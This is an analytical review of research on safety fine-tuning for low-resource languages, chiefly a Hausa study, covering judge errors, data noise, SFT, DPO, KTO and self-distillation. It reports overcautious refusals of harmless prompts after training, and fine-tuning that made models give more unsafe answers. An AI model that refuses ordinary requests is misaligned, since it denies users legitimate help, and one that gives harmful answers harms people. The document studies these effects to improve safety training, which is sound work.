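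The quality ratings also look too high. The model trained only on corrected examples told the user not to steal the candles and warned of legal consequences. It then advised them, roughly, to "avoid something good", yet the judge rated the response as high quality.

The count of false refusals is also a problem, because the judge's instructions put unhelpful non-answers under the same label as refusals. When asked for the name of Kano's king, the model trained on corrected examples replied, roughly, that the user should speak directly to make sure of not gaining access. The paper calls this an incorrect refusal, but it reads more like garbled text. Some of the fall from 81 to 49 may therefore reflect better Hausa rather than better judgement about when to refuse.

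The published rates don't show how much. The trained models' helpfulness rates, like the untuned model's, are too low to be consistent with their false refusal rates. Even a partial answer earns half credit, so the 18% helpfulness rate after SFT on the corrected set would imply a false refusal rate of at least 64%, but the paper reports 40.5%. The untuned model's rates also probably come from a number of prompts other than 200, since 9.6% of 200 is 19.2.

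A higher helpfulness rate also doesn't mean more accurate answers, because the judge saw only the prompt and the response, without a reference answer. It rated the larger-set SFT model's reply about the king as helpful, although the name was wrong. It also rated as helpful that model's reply that described *dahu*, a millet dish, as an organisation that looks after animals.

The researchers say they held out 500 harmful test prompts from across the corrected and uncorrected sets, but those sets add up to the 10,000 examples they say they used for training. Either the training sets were slightly smaller than stated, or some test prompts also appeared in training. If there was overlap, the model trained on the larger set would have seen more of the test prompts, which could have raised its quality score. The harmless prompts came from elsewhere, so this problem doesn't affect the false refusal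 rates.

If the researchers sampled the test prompts in proportion to the size of each set, about 350 of the 500 are uncorrected translations. The candle question is probably one of them, since the editors were supposed to replace Western shops. Separate scores for corrected and uncorrected test prompts would show whether the larger set helped only with prompts in the same machine-translated style.

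Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and relied on one automatic judge instead of native speakers. They warn against relying on small differences and say they still have to check the four trained models' quality scores on harmless prompts against the raw logs.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li et al., 2026) measured how often such judges agree with Hausa speakers. Three native speakers classified responses as refusals, harmful answers or "deflections", which neither refuse nor help, usually because the model misunderstood the request. Gemini 3.5 matched the speakers' majority label for 75.7% of the Hausa responses, slightly more often than two other judges. The Hausa study doesn't name its version of Gemini and used different labels, so its judge's error rate could be higher or lower.

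### DPO models that resemble the untuned one

Both DPO models score close to the untuned model on every measure, even though DPO was supposed to start from the SFT models and its results should have something in common with theirs. Quality on harmful prompts, for example, fell from 0.238 and 0.350 after SFT to 0.023 and 0.036 after DPO. The untuned model scored 0.021.

The printed responses show the same pattern. When asked what *dahu* is, the untuned model and both DPO models answered in Chinese, while both SFT models answered in Hausa. The untuned and DPO responses to the candle question all start with the same ungrammatical phrase. The paper describes another DPO response as nearly identical to the untuned model's.

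Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to DPO, which rewards a model for preferring one response to another, not for writing well. This could explain why the Hausa got worse, but it less easily explains why the models went back to writing almost the same sentences as the untuned model.

A fault in the training or testing setup would explain both. With LoRA, the results of SFT are stored in an adapter that must be loaded with the original model. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used DPO program, training starts from whatever model the user supplies and by default uses that model as the fixed reference too. A user who forgets the SFT adapter would therefore run DPO on the untuned model. The same pattern could appear if DPO started correctly but the researchers loaded only the DPO adapter for testing. An older version of the manual describes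 ways to avoid such mistakes, including merging the SFT adapter into the model before DPO.

This is an inference from the published scores and responses. Lemofouet and colleagues don't report this fault, and they may have used other software. They could check by loading the model exactly as they did for DPO and generating responses before any training. If the model loaded correctly, those responses should match the SFT model's. They should also confirm that they loaded both sets of trained weights for the test.

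If there was a fault, the two DPO rows show very little about uncorrected data, because neither model kept what it had learned in SFT. The researchers' own explanation is that the uncorrected pairs contain two safe responses, which give DPO little to learn from. But both sets came from the same English pool, so the original pairs should have been similar. Translation may have softened the rejected responses in the uncorrected set, but the researchers don't report how often this happened.

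### An experiment that separates amount from quality

Each of the 3,000 corrected examples began as a machine translation, so a better experiment could reuse most of the existing data. It could compare a model trained on the original translations with one trained on the corrected versions. The requests and the number of examples would be the same, so the comparison would isolate the effect of correction.

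They could also pick 900 of these examples at random and use both versions of them. A fifth training set would contain all 10,000 examples without corrections. The useful comparisons are these:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3,000 corrected and the same 3,000 uncorrected | The effect of correction |
| 3,000 uncorrected and 10,000 uncorrected | The effect of amount |
| 900 corrected and 3,000 uncorrected | Whether a small clean set beats a larger noisy one |
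| 3,000 corrected and 10,000 uncorrected | The same trade-off with more data |

These comparisons require no new corrections. A set of 10,000 corrected examples would require 7,000 more, or about 580 hours of work at five minutes each. That work makes sense only if the comparisons show that correction helps.

The models also need equal amounts of training. If each model trains on 10,000 examples in total, counting repeats, the largest set is used once, the set of 3,000 about 3.3 times and the set of 900 about 11 times. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used this kind of design to teach models to reason through hard problems. A model trained on 3,200 examples 16 times scored 34.0% on a difficult science test, while a model trained on 51,200 examples once scored 11.5%. They gave each training run its own learning-rate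 schedule, which is fairer than stopping a longer run early.

Repetition doesn't always help, though. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on 5,000 examples began to overfit after two passes, and fresh examples helped more than extra passes. Neither study measured refusal. The Hausa experiment should therefore include a second set of runs with two passes over each dataset, so that its conclusion doesn't depend on a single training length. Five datasets, two training lengths and three random seeds make 30 short runs.

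Every dataset should contain the same proportion of harmless requests with helpful answers, and a speaker of the language should check all of these examples. Otherwise the uncorrected examples could again reduce false refusals just by containing fewer real refusals.

The experiment should also include a starting model that writes better Hausa. In *AfriqueLLM* (2026), further pretraining on African-language text raised Llama 3.1 8B's English-to-Hausa translation score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 28.6 to 49.6. Using such a model alongside Qwen would show whether corrections matter more or less once the model knows Hausa reasonably well.

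About 500 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts would be enough to detect fairly small differences. Hausa speakers should check them all, and none should come from the same English originals as the training examples. Wang found that the standard error of a prompt-by-prompt comparison is usually close to that of a single model's score. With 500 prompts and a refusal rate of 60%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so the experiment would usually detect a difference of 6 points or more. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so these figures are only a rough guide. Collecting several responses per prompt would reduce the error. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing models question by question cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging several answers per question cut it to between 2 and 4.

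Thirty models would produce at least 30,000 responses, too many for speakers to label. An automatic judge could label them all as refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers or garbled text. Speakers could then label 200 random responses from the models trained on each dataset, without seeing the judge's labels. At a minute per response, this would take about 17 hours. If the judge makes more mistakes on responses from models trained with uncorrected examples, the researchers should use the speakers' labels to adjust its counts.

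The researchers should run DPO last, and only after the loaded models reproduce their SFT responses. They should also have Hausa speakers count how many preference pairs in each dataset still contain a harmful rejected response. They could then tell whether any difference between the DPO models comes from rejected responses that lost their harmful meaning or from clumsy Hausa.

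## How many examples are needed and which errors do damage

The Hausa comparison changed both the number and the quality of safety examples at once. A larger experiment in Hindi better shows how much filtering translated examples helps, but it didn't test refusals. Evidence about refusals comes from other studies, one of which found that training smaller models on a stronger model's responses to harmful prompts made them less safe.

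### Filtering 200,000 Hindi examples

Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Hindi base model from NVIDIA. Every mixed training set contained the same 200,000 English examples, which covered many kinds of task, plus between 20,000 and 200,000 examples translated into Hindi.

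The researchers compared Google's conventional translation software with Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model instructed to leave code, web addresses and formulas untranslated. Language models often decline to translate harmful text, so the researchers used a safety classifier to find the unsafe samples, about 5% of the data, and used Google's software to translate those in both versions.

Another language model then graded each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and formatting. The researchers kept only translations that scored 5 on every criterion, and checked that each response still suited its prompt. This removed about half the data. Much of the discarded half was probably usable, since one minor error could disqualify a translation.

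They tested the models in Hindi on open-ended questions (scored from 1 to 5), maths, following instructions, and conversation (scored from 1 to 10):

| Hindi examples added | Translator | Open questions | Maths | Instructions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.71 | 30.1% | 44.2% | 3.44 |
| 20,000 filtered | Language model | 4.12 | 38.7% | 45.4% | 4.32 |
| 40,000 filtered | Language model | 4.29 | 40.8% | 45.9% | 4.67 |
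| 200,000 unfiltered | Language model | 4.18 | 43.4% | 43.8% | 4.43 |
| 20,000 filtered | Google | 4.02 | 36.3% | 43.8% | 4.10 |
| 40,000 filtered | Google | 4.24 | 37.5% | 44.7% | 4.37 |
| 200,000 unfiltered | Google | 4.05 | 44.5% | 46.6% | 4.55 |

The first 20,000 Hindi examples helped most. When the language model translated them, they raised the maths score by 8.6 points, and the next 20,000 added only 2.1.

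The value of filtering depended on the translator. With the language model's translations, 40,000 filtered examples did better than 200,000 unfiltered ones on three of the four tests, but with Google's, the unfiltered set did better on three. Among the unfiltered sets, Google's translations gave better results than the language model's on three tests. Paul and colleagues' statement that the language model's translations gave better results on every test is therefore true only for the filtered sets.

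Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The conversation test had only 40 prompts. The instruction test had 848, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gaps of about 2 points between filtered and unfiltered sets could be chance. The maths result is the clearest, because the large unfiltered set did better with both translators. Clumsy Hindi may matter less in maths because a correct solution is still correct.

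The researchers also applied DPO after SFT, using either filtered or unfiltered data for both stages. Filtering gave no consistent gain. With each translator, the models trained on unfiltered data did better on three of the four tests, though often by very little, and fluency scores hardly changed. The main benefit of filtering was therefore shorter training time.

Keeping the English examples mattered more, especially when there was little Hindi data. A model trained on 20,000 Hindi examples alone scored 29.5% in maths, compared with 38.7% when the English data was included. With 100,000 Hindi examples, the gap was only 1.9 points. A team with a few thousand Hausa examples should probably keep English ones too.

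None of these tests measured refusal, and a refusal test would have revealed little about which translator is better for safety data, because Google translated the unsafe samples in both versions. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that translating only high-risk safety examples improves safety in Hindi, but the "selective translation" in the study's title means leaving code and formulas untranslated. The study suggests that imperfect translations of ordinary instructions do little harm, at least in a language with much more text online than Hausa.

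### Refusals that made models less safe

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used clean prompts but unreliable responses. The prompts, about 28,000 in ten languages, came from the public XSafety dataset. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses the same prompts, professionals proofread the translations twice, and more than 99% of a sample passed a later inspection.

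OpenAI's o1-mini responded to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on its responses. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. They tested the results on 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, counting unsafe answers separately from safe responses and from irrelevant or incoherent ones. The table shows unsafe-answer rates:

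| Model | Before training | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Gemma's 16.6-point rise comes from the worst of five training runs, but the average rise was 14.7 points. Qwen's smaller rise was also consistent across runs, while Llama's could be due to chance.

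In the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), the rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.2% to 25.3% for Gemma and from 8.0% to 14.1% for Qwen. Part of Qwen's rise came from better language skills. Before training, 87% of its Swahili responses were irrelevant or incoherent. Training reduced that share, and unsafe answers rose correspondingly.

The researchers blame much of the damage on ambiguous refusals. They had another language model sort o1-mini's responses, and it classified only 57.2% as simple refusals. Another 33.1% discussed the harmful subject at length while remaining technically safe. The other 9.7% fitted neither description and could include harmful or irrelevant responses.

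For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini condemned him but also mentioned motorways and efforts to reduce unemployment. After training, Gemma answered the same question with a list of his ideas that had appealed to Germans, including antisemitism. Gemma seems to have learned to discuss the subject but not o1-mini's judgement about where to stop.

Training on simple refusals alone led to a lower rate of unsafe answers than training on all the data. Qwen and Llama ended up safer than they started, but Gemma's rate was still more than twice its original level, so ambiguous refusals can't explain all of its decline in safety. Zhang and colleagues also suspect catastrophic forgetting. All three models lost between 5 and 8 points on a maths test, and most of that loss remained without the ambiguous responses in the training data.

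However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity. The simple set also left out the 9.7% of responses that fitted neither description, and it was 43% smaller, so the models had less training in which to forget their earlier refusals. Training on a random 57% of the responses would show how much the smaller size mattered. For the models trained on simple refusals, the researchers report only unsafe-answer rates and maths scores, so some of the improvement could come from incoherent responses rather than refusals.

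This is consistent with Kim and Kim's finding that reasons reduce false refusals. Their reasons were brief explanations of why a request was wrong, while o1-mini's ambiguous responses went on to discuss the subject. A team that copies refusals from a stronger model should keep the short explanations and remove the longer discussions.

### Results with about 1,000 examples

The best-known evidence that small safety sets work is from 2023 and covers only English. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) added safety examples to the ordinary instructions used to fine-tune Meta's first LLaMA model. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the model substantially safer. With 2,000, it responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The researchers suspect this happened because the training data had too few such prompts.

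Newer work has used similarly small sets in several languages. In a project from January 2026, Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, trained a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before responding, on about 1,000 English safety examples or translations of them. The model had 1.5 billion parameters. These are its average safety rates on a test called StrongREJECT, across English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi:

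| Training | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| English examples | 66.0% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% |

English examples alone produced more than half the total improvement. Translating the prompts helped further, while translating the reasoning added only about 2 points. Al Sahili doesn't give the size of each training set. If the translated sets combined all five languages, they could have had several times as many examples as the English set, so the further gain may not come from translation alone. An automatic judge did all the grading, and the Hindi results were uneven. None of the languages has as little text online as Hausa.

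Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, also started from 1,000 English examples, but they trained a guard model to reason about whether a text was harmful. For the final training stage, they used Google Translate to translate the examples into five more languages. In Bengali, the model's F1 scores on two tests were 72.1 and 73.6, close to the 70.5 and 73.9 of a similar guard model trained on 127,600 examples. Their model scored higher in English, at 78.9 and 84.3.

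The model in this work classifies text, although Lemofouet and colleagues describe the work as training a model to give a reason before refusing. Its scores therefore don't show whether a chat model could learn to refuse in Bengali from 1,000 examples. The 23-language study has the same limitation, because it used its 32 examples of each kind to recalibrate a classifier.

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports the broadest results on refusals in African languages. The researchers took 2,000 harmful English requests and replaced the dangerous words with labelled gaps, such as one for an illegal substance. A language model translated these templates into other languages and filled the gaps in several ways. It could do this without refusing because the templates were harmless. Each request could yield up to 15 harmful variants per language, along with harmless versions with the same structure.

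They then trained several chat models with SFT and DPO. These are unsafe-answer rates before and after training:

| Language | In the safety data? | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
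| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

The paper reports that training worked nearly as well in 16 languages missing from the safety data as in those it included. But most of the 16 are European, and Hausa did worse than their average in all three models. After training, Apertus gave unsafe answers to 6.9% of Hausa prompts and 9.7% of Zulu prompts, compared with an average of 2.3% across the 16 languages. Its rates in Yoruba and Amharic, which were in the safety data, fell below 2%. Examples in the target language still seem worth having, at least for some models.

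The training also made some results worse. Olmo's refusal rate on harmless Swahili prompts rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, and Apertus's on harmless Yoruba prompts rose from 0% to 27.3%. Olmo also became much less safe in Amharic, but the rates count only usable responses, so this decline in safety could partly reflect a change in which responses the judge could grade.

Based on these results, a reasonable first target for a model that already understands the language is 1,000 to 2,000 different harmful requests, with at least as many harmless ones. That figure is a judgement, because none of these studies compared smaller and larger sets of refusals in a low-resource language. Azime and colleagues' gains came from 46,306 examples. The requests also need to cover a variety of topics, since 15 versions of one burglary question cover only one.

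### Errors that change the response

Errors in training examples do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether they change what the model learns to do:

| Error | Example | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward language | A clear refusal with the wrong word order | To refuse clumsily |
| Lost meaning | "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" becomes "How do I feed my neighbour's dog?", still paired with a refusal | To refuse a harmless request |
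| Wrong label | Somebody marks a request for a fake prescription as harmless, so it gets a helpful answer | To help with one kind of harm |
| Harmful response marked as good | A preference pair favours the less harmful of two burglary plans | To give harmful answers |

Awkward language is usually the least serious kind of error. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) added errors to English training data and measured how well models judged whether reviews were positive or negative. A small Qwen2 model scored 94.4% after clean training, 94.3% when 40% of the training examples had grammar errors, and 57.7% when 40% had the wrong label.

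The grammar errors were only in the inputs, though, not in the responses a model learns to reproduce. They were also mild, such as "a apple", whereas a bad translation can be impossible to understand.

A grading rule from Azime and colleagues is also useful for sorting training examples. Their judge doesn't lower a response's safety score for poor grammar alone if the refusal is clear, but it rates a refusal followed by harmful help as unsafe, however well written.

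Wrong labels matter mainly through the responses they lead to. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked, but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They thought many of the requests labeled harmless could be harmful in some contexts. Training still made most of the models safer, perhaps partly because another language model checked the answers first, so a doubtful request didn't necessarily come with a dangerous answer.

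Harmful responses can do damage even when they are a small share of the data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. *CANARY* (2026) mixed harmful medical advice into fine-tuning data. When the advice made up 7.5% to 20% of the data, the model gave harmful responses to 13% to 27% of test prompts. Random text in the same proportions produced no harmful responses. The test had only 30 prompts, so these rates are imprecise. They would probably be lower in normal use, because the test used a technique that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning.

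This is a particular concern for the Hausa data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 43,452 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the English collection behind the Hausa training set. GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe. The paper explains that annotators had marked the safer of two responses, even when both were harmful. In one pair, somebody asks how to hide a number plate to get free petrol, and the preferred response recommends putting the plate in the boot. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

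The 7,000 uncorrected Hausa examples may be better than they appear from the 82.2% figure, because Lemofouet and colleagues describe those pairs as containing two safe responses, and GPT-4o-mini may also have been too strict. A team can check by running a judge on the English responses before translating them. This costs little and avoids paying speakers to correct the Hausa in harmful answers.

### Why consistent errors do more damage

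Two training sets with the same number of errors can produce very different models. Suppose a team trains a model on 100 refusals, 25 of them responding to requests about medicines, and translation spoils 20 of the 100. The damage depends on where the errors fall and whether they resemble each other:

| The 20 errors | Clear refusals | Most common faulty response |
|---|---|---|
| All different, spread across every topic | 80 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
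| The same wrong sentence, spread across every topic | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| The same wrong sentence, only in requests about medicines | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

SFT trains a model to give a response roughly as often as it appeared for similar prompts in the training data. In the first case, clear refusals outnumber the most common faulty response by 80 to 1. If the errors are only clumsy wording, all 100 examples still teach the model to refuse. In the second case, the ratio is only 4 to 1, so an unusual prompt could more easily produce the wrong sentence. In the third, the model will usually respond wrongly to requests about medicines, even though 80% of its training data is correct.

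Khan and Misri (2026, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*) measured a similar effect in a small model that chooses from a list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. They trained it on 2,818 examples after changing some of the labels. In the random condition, each wrong label could be any other option. In the consistent condition, they always replaced a given option with the one that models most often confused with it.

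| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 points |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 points |
| 20%, consistent | 79.4% | −7.4 points |

Consistent errors did more than twice as much damage as the same number of random errors, and nearly as much as twice as many random errors. Each result with wrong labels comes from one training run, and the consistent wrong labels were also more plausible than the random ones, which may have made the model more likely to learn them. The model wasn't being trained to refuse requests, so the exact figures won't apply to Hausa safety data.

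Machine translation probably produces many consistent errors, since it tends to translate a stock refusal the same way every time. Translation also softens the strongest language most, so it may spoil a large share of the examples about violence or abuse while leaving those about fraud intact. An average error rate for the whole dataset would hide this difference.

Repeated errors are at least easier to find. A team can list the most common refusal sentences in its translated data and ask a Hausa speaker to check each one. If 40 sentences account for most of 3,000 refusals, correcting them fixes most of the dataset in an hour or two. The speaker can then check a sample from each category of harm, starting with the categories that use the strongest language.

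## Choosing a training objective for noisy examples

The harm a faulty Hausa example does can depend on the training objective (the formula that training minimises). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a clumsy refusal teaches the model to write clumsy Hausa, but in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a pair of clumsy refusals teaches it almost nothing. Some newer objectives need no Hausa responses, so developers only have to check the prompts.

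### What SFT copies

SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a token. The loss falls as the model gives every token in the response a higher probability.

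Cross-entropy training pushes up the model's score for each token in the training example in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. A familiar word with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while a mistranslated word with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Surprising tokens therefore get the strongest pushes, and the loss doesn't distinguish the Hausa words for declining that the model needs to learn from the translation errors it shouldn't.

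### What DPO learns from a pair

DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy of the model, $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. It starts at zero because the model and its reference copy are identical before training. If training raises the log-probability of a refusal by 2 and lowers that of a harmful answer by 3, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

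Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the parameters that would raise a quantity fastest. Adding the first gradient makes the preferred response more likely, and subtracting the second makes the rejected response less likely.

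Suppose both responses in a Hausa pair are the same refusal, except that one ends in a word for "theft" and the other in a word for "stealing". The two gradients are identical up to that word, so they cancel. As a simplification, we can write each gradient as two numbers, the first for the pull towards refusing and the second for the choice of word. If the preferred response gives (10, 1) and the rejected one gives (10, −1), the difference is (0, 2), so the model learns which word to use but nothing about refusing. SFT on the preferred response alone would keep the full (10, 1).

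DPO also doesn't prevent a model from becoming less fluent. Its loss can fall while both the preferred and rejected responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Teams therefore usually run SFT first.

### Reversed pairs

A pair is reversed when the harmful answer carries the "preferred" label. Let $g$ be the difference between the two gradients in a correctly labelled pair, and let $e$ be the share of reversed pairs. At the start of training $m$ is zero and $\sigma(-m)$ is ½, so the average pull is

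$$(1-e)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g - e\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g = (1-2e)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g$$

With 20% of pairs reversed, 60% of the signal is left. More data can make up for this, at a price. The signal shrinks while the random variation between pairs stays at least as large, so matching a clean set takes at least $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs:

| Reversed pairs | Signal left | Pairs needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
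|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | At least 1,200 |
| 20% | 60% | At least 2,800 |
| 40% | 20% | At least 25,000 |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

Pairs of near-identical refusals also weaken the signal, but half as much as reversed pairs do. If 30% of pairs have no real contrast and another 10% are reversed, 50% of the signal remains (100% − 30% − 20%).

This arithmetic assumes that pairs are reversed at random. If 60% of the pairs about medicines are reversed, the signal on that topic is −20%, so training favours harmful answers.

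Reversed pairs also gain influence as training proceeds. As the model comes to prefer refusals by a larger margin $m$, the weight on each correct pair, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks and the weight on each reversed pair, $\sigma(m)$, grows. Their gradients cancel when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, where $e$ is the fraction of pairs that are reversed. With 20% reversed, this happens at a margin of about 1.4, while with clean data the margin could keep growing.

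### Noise-robust DPO and KTO

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects for an estimated share $\epsilon$ of reversed pairs:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The second term is the loss the pair would have with its labels swapped. If $\epsilon$ is right, the average loss equals the loss on clean data, so training no longer stalls at a margin of 1.4. But the method doesn't identify which pairs are reversed. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, it initially multiplies every pair's gradient by 1.67, including the reversed ones, so a team still needs the extra data. It also needs a good estimate of $\epsilon$. If a speaker reads 100 random pairs and finds 20 reversed, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 29%.

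Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Each example is one prompt with one response, which somebody has marked good or bad:

$$L_{\text{good}} = \lambda_g\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))\big]$$

$$L_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_b\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))\big]$$

Here $r$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model to its probability under the reference copy. The reference point $z$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from that copy, and the two $\lambda$ values set the relative weights of good and bad examples. The method is named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

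KTO suits translated data because translation often spoils only one response in a pair. Suppose translation makes 900 of 3,000 rejected answers harmless. A team using DPO loses 900 pairs, but a team using KTO can discard those answers and still train on 3,000 refusals and 2,100 harmful answers. Checking the data is also simpler with KTO, because a speaker of the language judges one response at a time.

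KTO also gives less weight to examples that strongly contradict the rest of the data, while DPO gives them more. If the other data has pushed the model so far against a response marked good that $\beta(r - z)$ is −3, the weight on that example's gradient in KTO is about a fifth of its starting value. In DPO, the weight at a margin of −3 is nearly twice its starting value. KTO's lower weight limits the damage from wrong labels, but it equally weakens training on correct refusals that are hard to learn.

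The systematic review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes one test, in a setting where preference pairs are hard to collect, in which SFT followed by KTO cut toxic output in Singlish by 99%. But Singlish draws heavily on English, so a model starts with far more relevant text for Singlish than for Hausa.

### Comparisons on the same prompts

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, from May 2026, compares these objectives on four chat models. The researchers trained the models on harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4o wrote a safe and a harmful response to each prompt, and SFT used only the safe ones. The researchers tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages.

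The paper calls its measure attack success rate, but it counts invalid responses (garbled or irrelevant ones) as well as unsafe ones. "Failure rate" is a better name. These are the failure rates, in percent, for two of the models:

| Training | Qwen-3-8B, Bengali | Qwen, Swahili | Qwen, Javanese | Llama-3-8B, Bengali | Llama, Swahili | Llama, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 94.9 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 69.5 | 39.4 |
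| SFT | 8.9 | 96.2 | 35.9 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 15.6 | 94.9 | 23.2 | 1.6 | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| rDPO | 18.1 | 95.2 | 23.2 | 7.0 | 29.5 | 10.8 |
| KTO | 15.2 | 95.6 | 21.3 | 1.6 | 43.8 | 5.4 |
| Reward-gap optimisation | 10.8 | 72.4 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 22.2 |
| Self-distillation | 3.8 | 67.6 | 16.8 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

On Qwen, SFT more than halved failures in Bengali, which was in the training data, but left Swahili as bad as before and made Javanese worse. The measure counts both dangerous and garbled answers as failures, so the Javanese result could reflect an increase in either or both. This pattern did not hold on a second test of 500 prompts that GPT-4o had translated, where SFT left Bengali almost unchanged (21.8% before, 22.6% after) and slightly improved Javanese. On Llama, SFT helped in all three languages.

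SFT's gains on Llama came with a drop in the model's score on a multilingual exam, from 48.2% to 17.7%. Guessing on the four-option questions would give 25%, so the model was probably refusing or failing to answer in the required form. DPO lowered the score only to 41.5%.

The comparison barely tests rDPO's intended use, because GPT-4o wrote the pairs to order and probably reversed few of them. Results for rDPO are also inconsistent. It had a lower average failure rate than DPO on Llama-3-8B (6.1% against 8.4%). But in *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on a different set of harmful prompts. In Bengali, rDPO raised the model's unsafe-answer rate from 40.1% to 60.7%, while DPO lowered it to 8.8%.

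### Self-distillation

The method in the last row of the table needs translated prompts but no responses. The researchers use one model in two roles. As the student, it receives only the Javanese request. As the teacher, it receives the same request, the English original, and an instruction to reason in English and then respond in Javanese. Training makes the student's predictions match the teacher's:

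$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D_t$$

$D_t$ measures how much the student's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's at token $t$ of a response. In the version shown in the table, the student writes the response and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. Another version, in which the teacher writes the response, gives similar results.

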